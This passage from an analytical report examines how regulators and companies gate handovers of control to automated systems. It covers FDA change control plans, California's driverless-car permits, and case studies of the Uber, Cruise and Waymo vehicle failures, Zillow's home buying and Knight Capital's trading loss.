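American regulators of medical devices have dealt more directly with software that keeps changing. Normally, the maker of a diagnostic program needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that wants to retrain its software every few months would spend much of its time waiting. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance divides the plan into three parts:

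1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol that fixes the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results a new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The maker can release a new version without another review if it stays within the plan and passes its tests. A significant change outside the plan still needs review. The law lets the FDA approve a plan only if the device would be safe and effective without any of the changes, so the original version remains an acceptable fallback.

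An early example, from before the law, is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The program helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists take images of the heart. According to the FDA's 2021 action plan for machine-learning software, the maker used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. Because the program guides a person who holds the probe, a bad update would do harm through its advice.

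Under a change control plan, the authority agrees to the gate before anyone has seen the new version's results, and the firm runs the test because it has the data and the engineers. This division of work is sensible, but the firm still judges its own result, and it may try many versions on the same test data until one passes by luck.

The plan should compare each update with the version that the FDA originally reviewed, or set a fixed minimum, because small losses can add up over successive updates. Suppose a program detects 92% of cases of a disease, and its plan allows each update to lower that rate by up to one percentage point. After ten updates the program could detect only 82% of cases, even though every update met the plan's limit.

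### How the legal tests compare with statistical gates

| | Example plant's gates | California deployment permit | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Daily cost, and overheating events per hour | Test miles, with no limit on crashes | Chosen in each plan |
| Confidence level | 95% | None | Chosen in each plan, if at all |
| Comparison | The legacy controller for cost, a fixed limit for overheating | None named | Usually a fixed standard or an earlier version |
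| Reporting afterwards | Chosen by the operators | Crashes, mileage, stranded cars and police notices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, plus anything the plan requires |
| Power to reverse | The operators | The DMV, in part or in full | The maker, or the FDA through recalls and other orders |

California's permit has almost none of the parts of a statistical gate. It requires test miles but no particular safety result from them, so 50,000 miles with three crashes would satisfy the mileage rule just as 50,000 with none would. The crashes matter only when DMV staff consider whether the risk is unreasonable. An applicant may include a confidence bound and a comparison with human drivers in its safety case, but the rules do not require either.

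No company could drive enough test miles to show that deaths and serious injuries are rare enough, so a strict statistical gate would keep every driverless car off the road. California instead lets companies start with limited evidence and keeps the power to cut back their operations quickly, which is a reasonable approach if the early fleets are small. But the permit rules do not tie the size of a fleet to the length of its record. A company that has just met the minimum requirements could apply to deploy a thousand cars instead of ten, and harm would then accumulate a hundred times as fast while the DMV was still learning whether the approval had been a mistake.

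The lack of numerical limits is harder to justify for more frequent events. The DMV already collects data on applicants' hard-braking events, system failures and miles driven, so it could set a maximum rate for each type of event and require an upper confidence bound below it. It could also borrow the FDA's method for software updates. A company would agree with the DMV in advance on driving tests and limits for near misses, and could then release any update that met them without waiting for a review. The DMV would have some control over the policy actually driving, and a company with an urgent fix would lose little time.

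## Why have handovers failed after the gates were passed?

The five systems in this section caused harm after a company or regulator judged them ready for more control. None is known to have passed a published statistical test, so "passing" mostly meant that someone responsible thought the evidence was good enough.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

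Uber's driving system fully controlled a modified Volvo, by day and night, at up to 45 miles per hour on routes the company had already mapped. One employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Arizona required no application for such tests, so the state had not reviewed the evidence.

Those miles provided very little evidence about the risk of a death. A car with 100 times the 2013 death rate for human driving would have had a 54% chance of covering those miles without killing anyone.

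The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

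The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Because Uber worried that the car would react violently to false alarms, the software delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. It then calculated that braking within its permitted limits could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

With 1.2 seconds left, full braking would have stopped the vehicle in about 68 of the remaining 73 feet, based on police calculations of the road's grip. Only a machine that braked instantly could have stopped in time, because a person would first have had to look up.

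The Volvo's own emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles per hour, the system's limit for handling pedestrians. Uber and Volvo solved the compatibility problem before tests resumed nine months later.

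The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet had simplified the record-keeping and the change let the company run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, and although managers seldom checked the footage, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

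Uber had assumed that one person would keep watching a system that rarely needed help. That assumption was much easier to test than the death rate, because people often look away. A few days of the existing video would have shown how much of the time that person was available as the fallback.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire crews. Days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

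On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to Cruise, its car could not avoid hitting her, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. InsideEVs reports that the car reached 7.7 miles per hour while dragging her.

The car pulled over, its fallback after a minor collision, because its estimate of its own state was wrong. Getting out of traffic is usually safer after such a collision, but not when somebody is under the car. Always stopping after a collision would have been better here, but would sometimes leave a car in a fast lane. A safer rule would let the car move only after establishing that nobody was under or against it.

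More test driving would probably not have found this fault. In a recall filing that November, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a 50,000-mile test has only a 0.5% chance of including such a collision. Engineers could instead have looked for the fault by listing the situations in which pulling over is dangerous and staging them with dummies.

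The dispute over disclosure began the next day, when Cruise briefed regulators. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown it footage only up to the car's first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the company had intended to play the full video, but connection problems in all but one of the first day's meetings may have kept regulators from seeing the whole accident clearly.

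Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and chose to let the "video speak for itself", according to Fortune (2024). Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who briefed the regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing that a human driver had caused the first impact.

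Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report's criticisms of Cruise are credible because they go against a client's interest, but the omission doesn't show that GM handled the matter well.

Cruise's other cars kept driving with the same fallback for the three weeks before the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then paused driverless rides in all its markets, and its chief executive resigned (OPB, *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies*, 2024).

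### Waymo on freeways, 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing on freeways. The following spring, its cars began driving into construction zones. The first part of the table comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The later events come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

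| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and the company restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | Waymo starts returning to freeways |
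| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes, followed by another software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off by cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo recalls 4,488 vehicles, with no permanent fix yet |

(Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July, so the cars may have driven without passengers at first.)

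Waymo attributed the May incidents to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The June update was meant to correct these faults and slow the cars near possible construction. The company's filing describes the changes but does not include the number of closures the cars had handled correctly before they returned.

Miles on open freeway provide almost no evidence of how a car handles closures, so a gate for this fault should count closures. To show with 95% confidence that a car handles at least 95% of them correctly, Waymo would need 59 successes in a row. Several cars passing the same closure should not count as independent tests, because Waymo's cars run the same policy and one badly marked closure can cause several of them to fail in a night. The 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three dates.

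The November update was also too recent to trust. Eight incidents had occurred in 37 days. If incidents were independent, Waymo would have needed 28 days without one to show with 95% confidence that the update had at least halved the rate. Three more cars entered closed lanes within three days.

In a separate but similar case, NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

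Waymo stresses that there were no injuries or collisions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Waymo describes the recalls as a standard part of improving its technology and says it is working with the DMV to return to freeways. It has paused driverless freeway rides in every state but still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

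Nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars passed safely. But eight incidents in five weeks, after an update meant to fix the same problem, are hard to dismiss as isolated.

The reversal worked well because the DMV acted on near misses before anyone was hurt and removed only the part of Waymo's permission that was causing trouble. Freeway driving had been available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The city service, with more than half a million rides a week, continued.

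The failure was in the decision to let the cars back onto freeways in the summer. Waymo was also slower to respond in the autumn. It had restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, but this time its cars were still using freeways after eight incidents, and the state had to stop them.

### Zillow's home-buying programme, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It made small repairs to each house and resold it, usually within months. The company based its offers on computer models' estimates of what each house would sell for. From February 2021, its automated valuation could serve as the opening cash offer on some homes.

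Zillow bought 3,805 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third. In its November 2 letter to shareholders, it reported that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter, and announced it would close its home-buying programme. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

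House prices had risen unusually fast that spring, then rose more slowly. Suppose a model expects prices to rise by 1.5% a month for the four months before resale, but they rise by only 0.5% a month. The company overestimates the resale price by about 4%, which can wipe out a thin profit margin.

Zillow also got its sales results too late to guide its buying. It sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, less than a third of the number it bought. Those sales tested offers it had mostly made months earlier, when the market was different and it was buying fewer homes.

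Sellers' choices can make this worse, although it is unclear how much they contributed to Zillow's loss. Suppose half the offers are $20,000 too high and half $20,000 too low, so the model is right on average. If sellers accept 60% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $10,000 on the homes it buys. Testing the model's accuracy on all homes would not reveal this overpayment.

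The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow was trying to catch up with its rival Opendoor and had limited how much its pricing experts could question the model's figures. So the company weakened a human check while increasing its exposure. It had no fallback for homes it already owned, because switching off the model only stopped new purchases.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital's failure shows how a rollout can go wrong even when the new code works, although the firm's trading software was not a learned policy. The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm.

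From July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, to prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a signal that had once switched the old function on.

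When trading opened on August 1, the new code worked on seven servers, but the same signal started the old function on the eighth. An earlier change had disconnected the count that stopped this function when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's engineers then rolled back the seven servers where the new code was working. This made the problem worse because it allowed the old function to run on those servers too, and the earlier version was no longer safe with the signals it was now receiving.

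Although the installation was staged, all eight servers began handling the new orders at the same market opening. Sending a few small orders through each server first, with an automatic limit on total trading, would probably have revealed the fault at a small fraction of the cost.

### Which gates could have caught the causes?

Most of these failures had more than one cause. For each cause, the table lists a gate that could have caught it and evidence that could not have revealed it.

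| Cause | Clearest cases | Gate that could have caught it | Evidence that could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions changed | Zillow | A gain gate repeated on recent results, with a cap on homes bought but not yet sold | A gain shown in an earlier market |
| The measure missed the harm | Waymo | A risk gate on entries into closed lanes | Injury-crash rates, however low |
| The company treated new conditions as already tested | Waymo | A separate risk gate for closures, counting closures passed correctly | Miles on city streets or open freeway |
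| The fallback was missing or harmful | Uber, Cruise, Knight | A risk gate for the fallback, tested from the states in which it must act | Normal running in which the fallback rarely acts |
| Pressure to widen | Uber, Zillow | A fixed gate before any increase in exposure or removal of a safeguard, with someone outside the project able to refuse | A test whose result managers can set aside |

Repeating the gain gate detects large changes much faster than small ones. Suppose the example plant's electricity prices change, and the candidate now costs 20 units a day more than the legacy controller instead of saving 8. If the operators run the legacy controller one day a month, they will probably detect the loss within about four months. If the candidate costs only 4 units more, they will need about 80 legacy days, or nearly seven years. The operators should therefore also watch for changes that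 could invalidate the original result, such as new electricity prices.

To choose a better measure, someone must first think of the harm. Entries into closed lanes were an obvious choice for Waymo after April. Before Cruise's accident, few people would have thought to count how often a car pulled over with someone underneath, and the count would almost certainly have been zero. Engineering analysis is more useful for a harm this rare, and a statistical gate can cover near misses, such as mistaking a front impact for a side impact.

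Uber could easily have overlooked a poor fallback during normal driving. If its system needed help once in 1,000 miles, an operator who missed half of those moments would fail to step in only once in 2,000 miles. Uber could have learned much more about its operators in an afternoon at a test track, by sending a dummy into the road at unexpected times.

Pressure to widen deployment is the hardest cause of failure to detect, because managers can have good reasons for each step. Uber's tablet did simplify the second employee's job, and Zillow was behind a competitor. The practical defence is to treat removing a safeguard as a new stage. Uber would then have had to show that one operator could watch the road as well as two could before it removed the second.

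### What the public record leaves out

Five dramatic cases don't show how often staged handovers fail, because nobody counts all the handovers that companies attempt. A successful handover, such as a cooling policy that saves 8% for ten years, may never appear in the news or in a research paper.

Needless delays are even harder to find. For example, if the AI Clinician would have helped patients, no hospital record shows which ones it would have saved.

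Failures in private systems can also stay hidden. Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA, and passers-by film its cars. If a new policy wears out the compressors in a cooling plant, the owner usually has no duty to tell the public and may not connect the wear with the policy. The public record therefore probably overrepresents road accidents relative to costly failures in factories and offices.

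Accident investigations also can't show which causes raise the risk of failure unless investigators examine successful handovers just as closely. The NTSB found poor supervision at Uber, but other companies may have supervised their operators just as badly without a death. Suppose 80% of all handovers come under pressure to widen the handover, and this pressure has no effect on the outcome. About 80% of failures would still show signs of it.
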